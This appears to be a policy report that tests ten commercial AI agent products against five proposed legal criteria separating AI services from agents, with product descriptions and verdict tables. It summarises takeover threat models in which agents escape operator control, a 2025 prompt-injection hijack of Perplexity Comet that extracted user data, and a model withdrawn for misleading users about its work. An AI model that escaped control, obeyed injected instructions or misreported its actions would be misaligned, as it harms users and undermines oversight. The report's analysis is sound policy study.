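# Where Commercial Coding and Computer-Use Agents Fall on Proposed Lines Between AI Services and AI Agents

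## The proposed line between AI services and AI agents

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The standard example is machine translation, which takes in a text, returns a translation, and then stops. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal. For example, a coding agent told to repair a faulty program decides for itself which files to open and which commands to run, and it may keep working for minutes or hours.

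This sense of "service" comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that a growing collection of services, especially one that included a service for building new services, could supply the abilities commonly expected to come from a single self-improving mind. Since then, researchers and campaigners have proposed several other ways to tell safe tools from hazardous agents, and a few have asked governments to ban some of the systems they consider hazardous. The bluntest law of this kind would be a services-only rule, which would permit AI services and prohibit any system that a chosen criterion classes as an autonomous agent.

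Any such line would now divide products that people already use. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents worked for organisations that were at least experimenting with agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest. Of the 30 widely used agents in the index, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

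### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own computes a likely continuation of the text it is given, and that output has no effect until a person or a program uses it. Developers train recent models with agent work in mind, but a model's ability to act comes from its scaffold, the ordinary software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of control that a model can have over a program, each with a line of sample code. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output, which has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model works as a router, and its output determines which of two paths the program follows, both already written by a programmer. The third level is the tool call, one action that a model takes through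 software, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button. The model's output names the tool and fills in the details, and the scaffold executes the call. The fourth level adds a loop, so the model's output also determines whether the work continues and what happens next. At the fifth, the model writes new code and the system runs it.

A coding agent starts work when the user types an instruction, which the scaffold passes to the model with a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a command that runs the project's automatic checks. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, including any error messages, to the text that the model processes next. The model then returns another tool call, perhaps to edit a file, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, reaches a limit on time or cost, or returns a question for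 the user. A run is all the work from the instruction to that stopping point. A computer-use agent has the same loop, but the scaffold supplies pictures of the screen and turns the model's outputs into clicks and keystrokes. As Staufer and colleagues stress, "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply intention or awareness.

An agent can ask the user to approve an action after the model proposes it and before it is executed. This approval prompt can be added or removed without changing the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from this point and treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what an agent is able to do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Conversely, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do almost nothing, but has a great deal of autonomy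 if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. A law based on power to act would therefore apply to the first agent but not the second, and one based on lack of supervision would apply only to the second.

Industry usage doesn't provide a ready-made boundary either. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares two companies' definitions. Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building agents, applies it to any system that uses a model "to decide the control flow of an application". On the ladder above, LangChain's definition includes the router, whereas Anthropic's seems to begin around the fourth rung. A statute that used "agent" without defining it could cover a two-way switch in a customer-service program. Staufer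 and colleagues, who needed a working definition to select products for their index, used practical thresholds, including write access to a computer and at least three tool calls without the user's involvement.

### Why some authors want a legal line

Most of the proposals are motivated by the fear that highly capable systems will pursue open-ended goals beyond human control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers cannot state exactly what they want from an agent, so the goal they give it may permit behaviour they never intended. Even with a perfectly stated goal, training can produce a system that behaves as intended throughout testing and then diverges after release. Whatever the goal, staying in operation and gaining resources will usually help to achieve it. If such a system also surpassed humans at planning, persuasion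 and programming, people might be unable to stop it. The likelihood of this is unknown, but the paper argues for acting anyway on the precautionary principle, which advises against running an experiment when the worst outcome is extreme.

Two of the same researchers had earlier drawn a conclusion for regulators in a short policy article in *Science* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). *Regulating advanced artificial agents* focuses on an agent built to maximise a reward that its operators may one day withhold. Such an agent has a strong incentive to escape the operators' control if it gets the opportunity. The article argues that tests are unlikely to expose this tendency in a system that plans well enough. A summary from CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, explains that a test of whether a system would bypass human control may have to give it a real chance to do so (*Regulating Advanced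 Artificial Agents*, 2024). Product-safety law normally lets a manufacturer show by testing that a product is safe. If no test can show this, the argument leads to prohibition.

Mitchell and colleagues base their conclusion on more immediate harms. A chatbot's wrong answer can mislead its reader, but a multi-step agent also carries its mistakes into later steps. Outsiders can hijack an agent with malicious instructions and have it send them confidential information. These harms don't require superhuman abilities, so the argument applies to products now on sale. But it supports a ban less strongly, because permissions, approval prompts and liability all reduce such harms. Mitchell and colleagues themselves favour "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control.

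Proponents also argue that society would give up little by building services instead of agents. Drexler argued that customers want self-driving cars, translations and spacecraft designs, none of which requires a self-modifying agent with its own aims. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting, but could still help researchers design experiments. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, makes the strongest claim. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) states that tools built for specific problems could deliver almost all the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on most intellectual tasks.

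That claim is about forgoing AGI, and it does not apply to a ban on today's agents. The Future of Life Institute counts self-driving cars among the benefits of AI tools, yet it also classifies autonomous vehicles as an example of strong autonomy. It uses "tool" to mean an AI that people can control with a degree of assurance that matches the risk, which is a much wider category than systems that never act. Drexler likewise treats agents as one class of service and expects people to want bounded, task-focused ones. A services-only rule could therefore forbid some of the systems that the people who inspired it promised to keep.

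### The five proposed tests

Five criteria are specific enough to serve as legal tests. Four come from works already named. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, share the fifth, though he presents the essay as his own opinion, not the institute's official position.

| Test | Author and year | What the author asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task, time and resources | Drexler, 2019 | No ban; a description of AI development as the provision of services, with guidelines that would keep it on that path |
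| Power to act | Mitchell and colleagues, 2025; Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | The former: that developers not build fully autonomous agents. The latter: research on a non-agentic alternative, which could also serve as a guardrail on agents |
| The user's role | Feng and colleagues, 2025 | A descriptive scale of five autonomy levels, with certificates from a third party |
| Planning horizon | Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | A ban on building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strict controls on the resources needed to build them |
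| Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined | Aguirre, 2025; Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Safety requirements that rise by tier, with prohibition above a cap on computing power; Aguirre also argues that nobody should build AGI |

All of these are proposals from researchers and advocates, and none is an enacted services-only rule.

Cohen and colleagues come closest to proposing a ban on agents, but theirs would apply only to systems that plan over long periods far better than people do. The Centre for Future Generations, a policy institute, has recommended that governments adopt a version of this ban that would last until developers know how to build long-term planning agents that are transparent and fully controllable.

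The tiered scheme prohibits outright only models that take more than 10^27 operations to train or more than 10^20 operations per second to run. Below that cap, an agent could stay on the market if its developer met the requirements of its tier, which range from none to formal guarantees of control. Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. That is a reasonable description of a spectrum of technology, but it is hard to base a statute on, since a court has to decide on which side of the line a particular product falls.

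### From criterion to verdict

This report applies every test to the same ten products to show how the tests differ. All ten were on the market at some point between 2024 and 2026. Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are coding agents. ChatGPT agent and Perplexity Comet operate websites for their users, while ChatGPT deep research and Edison Scientific's Kosmos carry out research. HubSpot's Breeze agents do marketing, sales and support work for businesses, and OpenAI Dots are personal agents. GitHub Copilot inline completion suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. It is the control case because a test that prohibited it would prohibit autocomplete.

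Each product receives one of three verdicts under each test. It is "permitted" if it falls on the service side of the line in every mode, and "prohibited" if it falls on the agent side in every mode. A mode is a setting that changes how much the product does without the user. If the answer changes with the setting, the verdict is "depends on the mode". A coding agent that can either ask before each command or work unattended overnight might well receive this last verdict under a test of the user's role. Its developer could then comply by selling it without the unattended mode. Such a rule would in practice regulate a setting, so inspectors would need to know how customers had configured the product as well as what the developer had shipped.

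Whether a product passes a test depends on the test's wording, and the result should not be read as the opinion of the person who devised it. Drexler never proposed turning his criterion into a prohibition, so he would not necessarily want a product that fails it taken off the market. Feng and colleagues built their scale to help developers choose a suitable level of autonomy, and they did not propose a cut-off between lawful and unlawful agents. Cohen and colleagues proposed the only explicit ban, but they limited it to "sufficiently capable" planners. A rule that kept their planning horizon and dropped the capability threshold would cover many more systems than they proposed to ban.

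Several of the criteria also lack the numerical thresholds a statute would need. Drexler's "bounded" could mean limited to a minute or to a month. The Future of Life Institute calls a system strongly autonomous if it performs "many-step tasks" without "significant human oversight". A regulator would have to decide how many steps count as "many" and whether one approval prompt an hour counts as "significant" oversight. Those decisions can determine how products near the line are classified.

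## The products used as test cases

A regulator must know how a product behaves to apply a legal threshold to it, but developers scatter that information across help pages, release notes and launch announcements. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 agents and found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. They read documentation and tried demos but ran no experiments, so their AI Agent Index mostly records what companies say about their own agents. The index's website lists five of the ten panel products: Claude Code, Codex, ChatGPT agent, Comet and HubSpot's Breeze agents. The index excludes GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool. OpenAI released Dots nine months after the index's cut-off date, which its *Further Details* gives as 31 December 2025.

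### Coding agents

The control case is GitHub Copilot inline completion, the oldest product on the panel, which GitHub put on general sale in June 2022. The editor shows suggested lines in grey and inserts them only if the programmer presses Tab; continuing to type discards them. A run takes about a second and involves no tool calls. GitHub also sells coding agents under the Copilot name, but the control case is the completion feature alone.

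Cognition, a start-up, presented Devin in March 2024 and put it on general sale that December. The user assigns a job through a web page or a workplace chat channel. Devin then works on its own computer in the cloud, with a command line, a code editor and a browser, and doesn't ask before each command. The main checkpoint comes at the end, when Devin submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague can review before merging it into the main code. Devin keeps notes about the customer's project between runs. In 2025 Cognition advised customers to give it jobs that would take a human engineer about three hours or less.

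Claude Code, which Anthropic previewed in February 2025 and released generally that May, usually runs in a terminal on the user's own machine. It can therefore reach real files, credentials and network connections unless the user restricts its access. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes that determine how much it does without asking. In Manual mode, the program stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In acceptEdits mode, the model can edit, copy, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. In plan mode, the model explores the code and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source files until the user approves.

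In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place before they run. It blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text that the main model has read. If the review returns no verdict, the program denies the action. Auto mode also nudges the main model to continue without asking clarifying questions. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it in place of review on sensitive work.

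The bypassPermissions mode drops the classifier too. Some limits still apply, including any rule that forbids a particular tool. The product also still asks before the most destructive deletions, but the user can turn that prompt off.

Anthropic has changed which of these modes new users start in. When it previewed the classifier on 24 March 2026, the default required approval for "every file write and bash command", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became available to all users on 10 July. By November it was the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Administrators can disable it, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health data start in Manual mode.

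In recent versions, Claude Code also starts in Manual mode when a script calls it with no person present. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt, it denies any action that needs approval, unless the developer has allowed the action in advance or chosen another mode.

OpenAI used the name Codex for two releases in spring 2025, a command-line program in April and a cloud agent in May. Codex relies less on asking for permission and more on a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. It can work without interruption inside the sandbox but needs approval for actions that cross the boundary. Under a setting called Auto-review, a separate Codex agent reviews these requests. OpenAI says this agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI defends the feature partly on economic grounds,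 arguing that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. Full access, the least restricted setting, removes the sandbox.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI merged Codex, previously a separate desktop program, into a single ChatGPT application that also includes an ordinary Chat mode and an office agent called Work, as PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* reported. A services-only rule that permitted Chat and prohibited Codex would therefore treat two parts of the same application differently.

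### One coding run, step by step

In January 2025 Anthropic published the log of a short coding run that predates Claude Code but follows the same loop. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its scaffold gave it one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The task came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The bug was in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, where a component called RidgeClassifierCV rejected the option `store_cv_values` even though one of its outputs depended on that option.

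The run began when the scaffold passed the model the fault report, the location of the code and an instruction to fix the problem. The model's first tool call listed the folders, since the prompt didn't describe the project's layout. The model then wrote and ran a small script that used the rejected option. The script crashed with a message that the option was unexpected, which confirmed that this copy of the code had the reported fault.

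After reproducing the fault, the model found and read the component's definition. It edited the definition so that the component accepted the option and passed it to the code that did the calculation. It then reran the script, which no longer crashed, and submitted its work, ending the run after 12 steps. The work passed the benchmark's own tests, which the model had not seen.

Nobody approved anything during this run because the scaffold had no approval prompts. In Claude Code, the number of prompts for the same steps would depend on the mode. In Manual mode, the user would probably see at least four: to create the script, run it, edit the component and run the script again. If the user had chosen to accept edits automatically, only the two prompts for running the script would remain. In auto mode, the user would see no prompts unless they had set a rule requiring one, and the classifier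 would probably allow a local test script. An approval prompt only pauses a run, since the pending action goes ahead once the user agrees.

The "steps" in a legal definition are also hard to count. In this log, whoever asked for the fix gave one instruction, the scaffold recorded 12 steps, and the fix changed a few lines of the library.

### Browser and computer-use agents

ChatGPT agent is OpenAI's successor to Operator, a preview released in January 2025 that could click, scroll and type on websites. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (17 July 2025) describes how the new product combines those abilities with the report-writing of deep research. The agent works on a virtual computer in the cloud with two browsers, one visual and one text-only, and a terminal with limited network access. It can also read from connected services such as Gmail.

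One of OpenAI's launch examples was a request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The agent would look for recipes and fill a basket at an online shop. If the shop required an account, the user would take over the browser to log in, and OpenAI does not collect what the user types there. The agent would then ask for confirmation before buying. The rules are stricter for email, which the agent can send only while the user watches. OpenAI trained the model to refuse bank transfers.

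The user can interrupt a run at any point to change the instructions, or stop it and keep the partial results. Website cookies persist after a run, so the agent may still be logged in to those sites on the next run. At launch, OpenAI limited subscribers to Pro, its most expensive plan, to 400 messages a month and other paying users to 40. It did not give a maximum run time in its announcement.

In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that the user initiated every task, and that agents should in future act without a request. But the launch version of ChatGPT Agent already let the user schedule a completed task to recur without a new request, for example to produce a report every Monday morning.

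ChatGPT agent may no longer be for sale. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still described the product's schedules and confirmations in September 2026, but OpenAI has marked the launch announcement as outdated, and over the summer users of its forum complained that the menu entry had vanished. One contributor to the thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* reported that it had been missing on every device for more than a month. Others in the thread concluded that ChatGPT Work had replaced it, and objected that Work could not hand the browser over to them for a login. On 25 August, OpenAI gave Work a way to use websites that require a login, with confirmation before a payment or reservation, according to *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. The function has survived under another name, so a law that listed products by name would have needed an amendment within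 about a year.

Perplexity's Comet, released in July 2025, is a web browser with a built-in agent. The agent works in the user's own browser, with the user's accounts, and can draw on connected services. Staufer and colleagues placed Comet at the top of their autonomy range because, once the user sends a request, it proceeds without the approval gates that ChatGPT agent has, and the user can't easily steer it until it finishes. They found no documented sandbox for Comet and no safety evaluation specific to it. Security researchers showed in 2025 that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of the agent, and that specially written links could extract data from connected services.

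The two products also differ in how easily outsiders can identify their traffic. ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its requests, so websites can check where they come from. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. An inspector enforcing a services-only rule could trace ChatGPT agent from outside but would need Perplexity's cooperation or a court order to trace Comet.

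### Research agents

ChatGPT deep research, released in February 2025, takes a question and returns a report with citations. OpenAI said at launch that a run would take 5 to 30 minutes. The agent plans its own searches and follows up on what it finds, so it has the same loop as a coding agent, but it produces a document.

In September 2026 OpenAI added deep research to Work and Codex, where it can draw on the user's files and connected apps as well as the web. The user can steer it during the run and ask for a presentation, a spreadsheet or a website instead of a report. Anyone classifying deep research as a service or an agent now has to specify which version they mean, because the one in Codex is available alongside tools that can make extensive changes.

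Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, has a narrower purpose and much longer runs. The user supplies a research objective and a dataset. The system then repeats a cycle of literature search, data analysis and hypothesis generation for up to 12 hours, with several agents working in parallel on each cycle. The agents share findings through a common record, which Edison calls a world model. In its technical report of November 2025, Edison said that Kosmos read about 1,500 papers and executed 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in Kosmos's reports accurate. Edison charged $200 a run at launch.

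Kosmos runs unsupervised for 12 hours without requesting approvals. It needs few, since it runs its code in its own environment and ends by delivering a report. Because it runs for so long but can change almost nothing outside that environment, it is useful for comparing tests that measure duration with tests that measure reach.

### Agents that start work without a fresh request

A standing agent stays active between requests and can start work on a schedule or in response to an event. HubSpot's Breeze agents, launched in September 2024, are an example. A business customer builds one by filling in a template. Once deployed, the agent can start when an event occurs, such as a change to a record, and it works mainly in the customer's own databases and business tools.

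When a customer creates an agent, HubSpot requires approval for its actions by default. The customer can turn this off, and Staufer and colleagues note that automatically triggered agents can then work in the background without any approval. They also list Breeze among four agents for which they found no documented way to stop a run. If a Breeze agent broke a services-only rule, HubSpot and the customer could each plausibly blame the other, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the agent and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

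OpenAI Dots go further, because a Dot can decide what to work on. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Each Dot has its own cloud computer and access to the apps the user connects. *Getting started with your dot* says that a Dot starts with the user's ChatGPT memory, learns how the user likes to work and can make progress between conversations. The user chooses what it may do alone and can pause it at any time.

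OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot notices the sale, checks whether the shop refunds the difference and starts a refund request once the user approves. The agent begins this particular task without being asked, and the user's only decision comes near the end.

Two journalists' tests give a better idea of ordinary use. Shipper's Dot sorted his messages and managed other ChatGPT conversations for him (*Vibe Check*, 2026). While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he had not read. Shipper also often ran into permission faults and dropped messages, and sometimes neither he nor the Dot could tell which computer it was supposed to be working on. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer had his Dot fill in a form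 for an insurance broker, and it found his lease, searched city websites and checked budget documents to do so. It also declined a radio interview that conflicted with his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

People who don't watch the agent work have to rely on its own account of what it did. The day before Dots launched, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly misled users about what it had done. Dots launched with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers better aligned.

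The default approvals are clearest for spending money. US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). For other actions, users largely decide what a Dot can do without approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules for this purpose and a separate check before a Dot acts. Two customers' Dots may therefore differ greatly in how much they do alone.

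Meta's Muse, the closest comparison to Dot, is also an always-on assistant. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) treats the two as direct rivals. Muse is free and aimed at consumers, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta's plan therefore depends on Muse being able to take part in purchases, whereas OpenAI could sell a version of Dot that never bought anything.

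### How the products changed between 2024 and 2026

Sellers reported much longer runs over the course of 2025. When OpenAI launched the Codex cloud agent in May, it said most tasks would take one to 30 minutes. It reported in September that GPT-5-Codex had worked independently for more than seven hours, and in November that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours. Anthropic said in September that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. The first figure describes typical tasks, but the other three are best cases from the companies' own trials, so a customer's usual run may be far shorter.

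Later releases added features for long assignments. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* list a "goal mode" for Codex among the updates of 21 May 2026. ChatGPT Work followed in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes how a user can start a task on a phone and check on a longer-running workflow between meetings. The length of a run is no longer obvious for a Dot that watches an internet bill month after month.

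Agents also began to work in parallel. Cognition's second version of Devin, released in April 2025, let a user run several agents at once. The Codex cloud agent did the same a month later and gave each task a separate sandbox. A person still assigned the tasks in those products. By 2026 agents could coordinate with one another. Claude Code's documentation describes messages between agents, which the classifier reviews before delivery in auto mode. Shipper's Dot likewise started and supervised other ChatGPT conversations.

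In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 agents working in parallel had written a C compiler. The project took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, and produced roughly 100,000 lines of code. A simple script started a new session whenever an agent finished the last one. Under the definition used here, each session was a separate short run, though an observer would have seen one continuous project.

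The ability to start work on a schedule or in response to an event spread from business software to consumer products. Breeze had it early, and from July 2025 ChatGPT agent could repeat a finished task. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI introduced shared agents for teams, powered by Codex, which "can keep working even when you're not", according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pulls data every Friday, draws charts and sends a report to the team. Claude Code can now also start on a schedule in the cloud.

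By late August 2026, paying individuals could set ChatGPT Work to start a task in response to a new email, a chat message or a change to a pull request. Free users could have up to three active scheduled tasks, running at most once a day, but no event-driven ones. If an action needs approval, the triggered task waits for the user to review that action. Starting a run and approving its riskier steps are therefore separate settings, and a law that regulated only one would not affect the other.

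The fourth change is in who gives approval. The classifier in Claude Code and the reviewing agent in Codex both make approval decisions that earlier versions left to the user. Another Anthropic product extends this to the end of the run. *Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) describes an agent that can approve pull requests under a written policy, a step where a person traditionally checked a coding agent's work. Mawer, a software engineer, thinks the idea is sound but objects that the permissive starter policy doesn't protect the files that steer a team's agents. He would let such a system add human reviewers to a change but never remove them.

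A statute that required "approval" without saying whose would allow all three arrangements. If it required a person's approval, it would rule out the mode Claude Code now starts in.

### The panel in one table

The second column gives each product's release and the latest date at which its availability is confirmed. Only Dots are confirmed as available in December 2026. Claude Code's latest confirmation is from November, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* show Codex receiving a new model in autumn 2026. The entries for Devin, Copilot, Comet, Kosmos and Breeze are based on information from 2025, and their settings may have changed since. A dash means that any entry would be a guess.

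| Product | Released; last confirmed on sale | What starts a run | What ends it | Longest reported run | What it can read and change | What it keeps between runs | Approval by default | What the most autonomous mode removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot inline completion | June 2022; 2025 | The user's typing | One suggestion | About a second | Reads nearby code; changes nothing unless the user accepts | Nothing | The user accepts each suggestion | No such mode |
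| Devin | Preview March 2024, general sale December 2024; 2025 | A user's request | A pull request, a question or a stop by the user | — | Its own cloud computer and the customer's code | Notes on the project | None for each command; review of the pull request | — |
| Claude Code | Preview February 2025, general release May 2025; November 2026 | A user's request, a script or a schedule | A final answer, a question or a stop by the user | Over 30 hours (Claude Sonnet 4.5, company trial) | Files, commands and network on the user's machine | Project instructions and saved sessions | A second model reviews actions; in Manual mode, the user approves most edits and commands | Review by the second model and nearly all prompts |
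| OpenAI Codex | April and May 2025; autumn 2026 | A user's request | A finished result, a question or a stop by the user | Over 24 hours (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, company trial) | Files inside a sandbox; more with approval | Project instructions and optional memories | Actions that cross the sandbox boundary | The sandbox and its prompts |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025; September 2026, apparently replaced by ChatGPT Work | A user's request or a recurring schedule | A finished result or a stop by the user | — | A virtual computer, websites and connected apps | Website logins | Purchases and other consequential actions; emails need supervision | A schedule removes the need for a fresh request |
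| Perplexity Comet | July 2025; December 2025 | A user's request | The end of the task | — | Websites and connected services, through the user's browser | Browser logins | None once the task has started | Nothing left to remove |
| ChatGPT deep research | February 2025; September 2026 | A user's request | A report with citations | 30 minutes (upper figure at launch) | Reads the web, files and connected apps; writes a document | The finished report | None for each search | — |
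| Kosmos | November 2025; November 2025 | A research objective and a dataset | A report | 12 hours | Reads papers and the dataset; runs code in its own environment | — | None during the run | Nothing left to remove |
| HubSpot Breeze agents | September 2024; December 2025 | A user's request, an event or a change in data | The end of the workflow | — | Customer records and connected business tools | Changes to the customer's records | Actions need approval unless the customer turns this off | All approval during the run |
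| OpenAI Dots | September 2026; December 2026 | A request, a standing assignment or the Dot's own observation | No fixed end; the user can pause it | Open-ended | Its own cloud computer, connected apps and signed-in websites | ChatGPT memory and learned preferences | Purchases, and whatever else the user's rules reserve | Approval for actions the user has allowed in advance |

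## Test of a bounded task, bounded time and bounded resources

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His 2019 report describes services as typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He had used nearly the same words in a 2018 talk to describe what AI systems did at the time. The neater one-sentence definition now in use comes from *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, which contrasts a service with an "agentic AGI" that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for a collection of services that together cover every task.

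Agents can meet this definition. Drexler calls self-driving cars agents, but their software's task is limited to driving particular cars, usually on particular streets. He contrasts such systems with ones whose goals are unlimited in scope and concern the indefinite future. One of his examples is a system with internet access that aims to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could crash a power grid to profit from a bet on falling share prices, and no amount of money would complete its objective.

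The bounds matter to Drexler because he thinks instrumental convergence, the tendency for survival and gathering resources to help achieve almost any goal, holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system's goal ends once it has translated the current sentence, so surviving until next week would not help achieve it.

A bounded task isn't enough, however. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The game has a clear end, but nothing limits the resources the player may use to win. A legal test based on Drexler's definition therefore needs to require bounds on the task, the time and the resources.

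### Three questions for an inspector

An inspector could check the definition with three questions about a run:

- Is there a stated end condition? Somebody must have written down, before the run starts, a result that an outsider could recognise as the end of the work.
- Is there a time limit? The scaffold must stop the run at a set time, finished or not.
- Is there a resource limit? The scaffold must also stop the run when it reaches a ceiling on money, computing or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

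Under the hypothetical rule, a system is an agent if the answer to any of the questions is "no". The limits have to be built into the scaffold because a model may not follow an instruction to be quick.

These questions leave out two things Drexler wanted developers to specify, scope of action and permissible side effects. His short formula doesn't mention them, but elsewhere in the report he says that conventional objectives have bounds on both, as well as on purpose and allocated resources. A coding agent capped at a few thousand tokens could pass the test and still delete a customer database with one command.

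### One coding agent, three assignments

Consider a coding agent with the same model, tools and permissions in each of three assignments. The figures are illustrative.

In the first assignment, a developer asks the agent to fix the scikit-learn bug in which RidgeClassifierCV rejected the `store_cv_values` option. The task is complete when a script that uses the option runs without an error and the project's automated checks pass. The developer allows 200,000 tokens and one hour. After each model call, the scaffold updates the total number of tokens used and ends the loop if the total reaches the cap.

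The run needs a time limit as well as a token cap, because a check that hangs could keep it waiting all night without using another token. With both limits in place, the answer to all three questions is yes, and the agent is providing a service. That remains true if it runs out of tokens and returns a half-finished repair, since the test requires the run to stop, not to succeed.

The second assignment fails on all three questions. The developer types "improve this codebase until I tell you to stop" and goes home. Once the agent has repaired the obvious faults, it can reorganise files, rewrite comments and add checks indefinitely. The developer expects to stop it in the morning but has set no time limit, so the run will continue if the developer is ill. The only limit on spending may be whatever remains in the account.

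The overnight job becomes much harder to classify if the developer tells the agent to hand in its best set of improvements at 7 a.m. and spend no more than $50, and the scaffold enforces both limits. Its time and resources are now clearly bounded. It is debatable whether "the best you can do by seven" counts as an end condition, but Drexler's account of engineering design suggests that it should. He describes a system that repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs, and he regards this as a bounded task because the materials, time and money are finite. Edison's Kosmos also works on an open research question until it delivers a report. It would be inconsistent to permit Kosmos and prohibit the overnight job with a deadline.

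In the third assignment, the agent watches the repository, where the project's code is stored, and repairs whatever breaks. The assignment continues even when nothing is broken, because the next change may break something. It has no end date, and a limit on the resources used for each repair would not limit the total. Taken as a standing assignment, it also fails on all three questions.

But an agent can keep monitoring a system without running the model continuously. An ordinary script can wait for an automatic check to fail and then start a new run with the error message. That run ends with a proposed repair and can have the same one-hour and 200,000-token limits as the scikit-learn job. The seller could therefore describe the product as a long series of services. Drexler's report gives this description some support, since it lists monitoring and upgrading other systems among the tasks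 that are "bounded in scope and duration". The result depends on whether the law applies the test to each repair or to the instruction that keeps producing repairs.

The same product thus switches between service and agent without any change to the model, so an inspector could not classify it by examining only the software as shipped.

### Verdicts on the panel

Each entry in the table is based on the whole assignment, so a recurring job counts as one undertaking, not many separate runs. A dash again means that any entry would be a guess. "Depends on the mode" covers products that would pass if the seller or customer capped each task and switched off open-ended assignments.

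| Product | Stated end condition | Time limit | Resource limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot inline completion | One suggestion | About a second in practice | A few lines of text and no tool calls | Permitted |
| Devin | A pull request | — | — | Depends on the mode |
| Claude Code | Set by the user's task; none for an indefinite schedule | Depends on the set-up | Depends on the set-up | Depends on the mode |
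| OpenAI Codex | Set by the user's task | Depends on the set-up | Depends on the set-up | Depends on the mode |
| ChatGPT agent | A finished result; none for a recurring schedule | None announced at launch | A monthly message allowance, with no announced cap per run | Depends on the mode |
| Perplexity Comet | The end of the user's task | — | — | Depends on the mode |
| ChatGPT deep research | A report | 30 minutes, by OpenAI's launch estimate | Implied by the short run | Permitted |
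| Kosmos | A report | 12 hours | Implied by the time limit and a flat price | Permitted |
| HubSpot Breeze agents | The end of each workflow; none for the deployment | — | — | Depends on the mode |
| OpenAI Dots | None | None | — | Prohibited |

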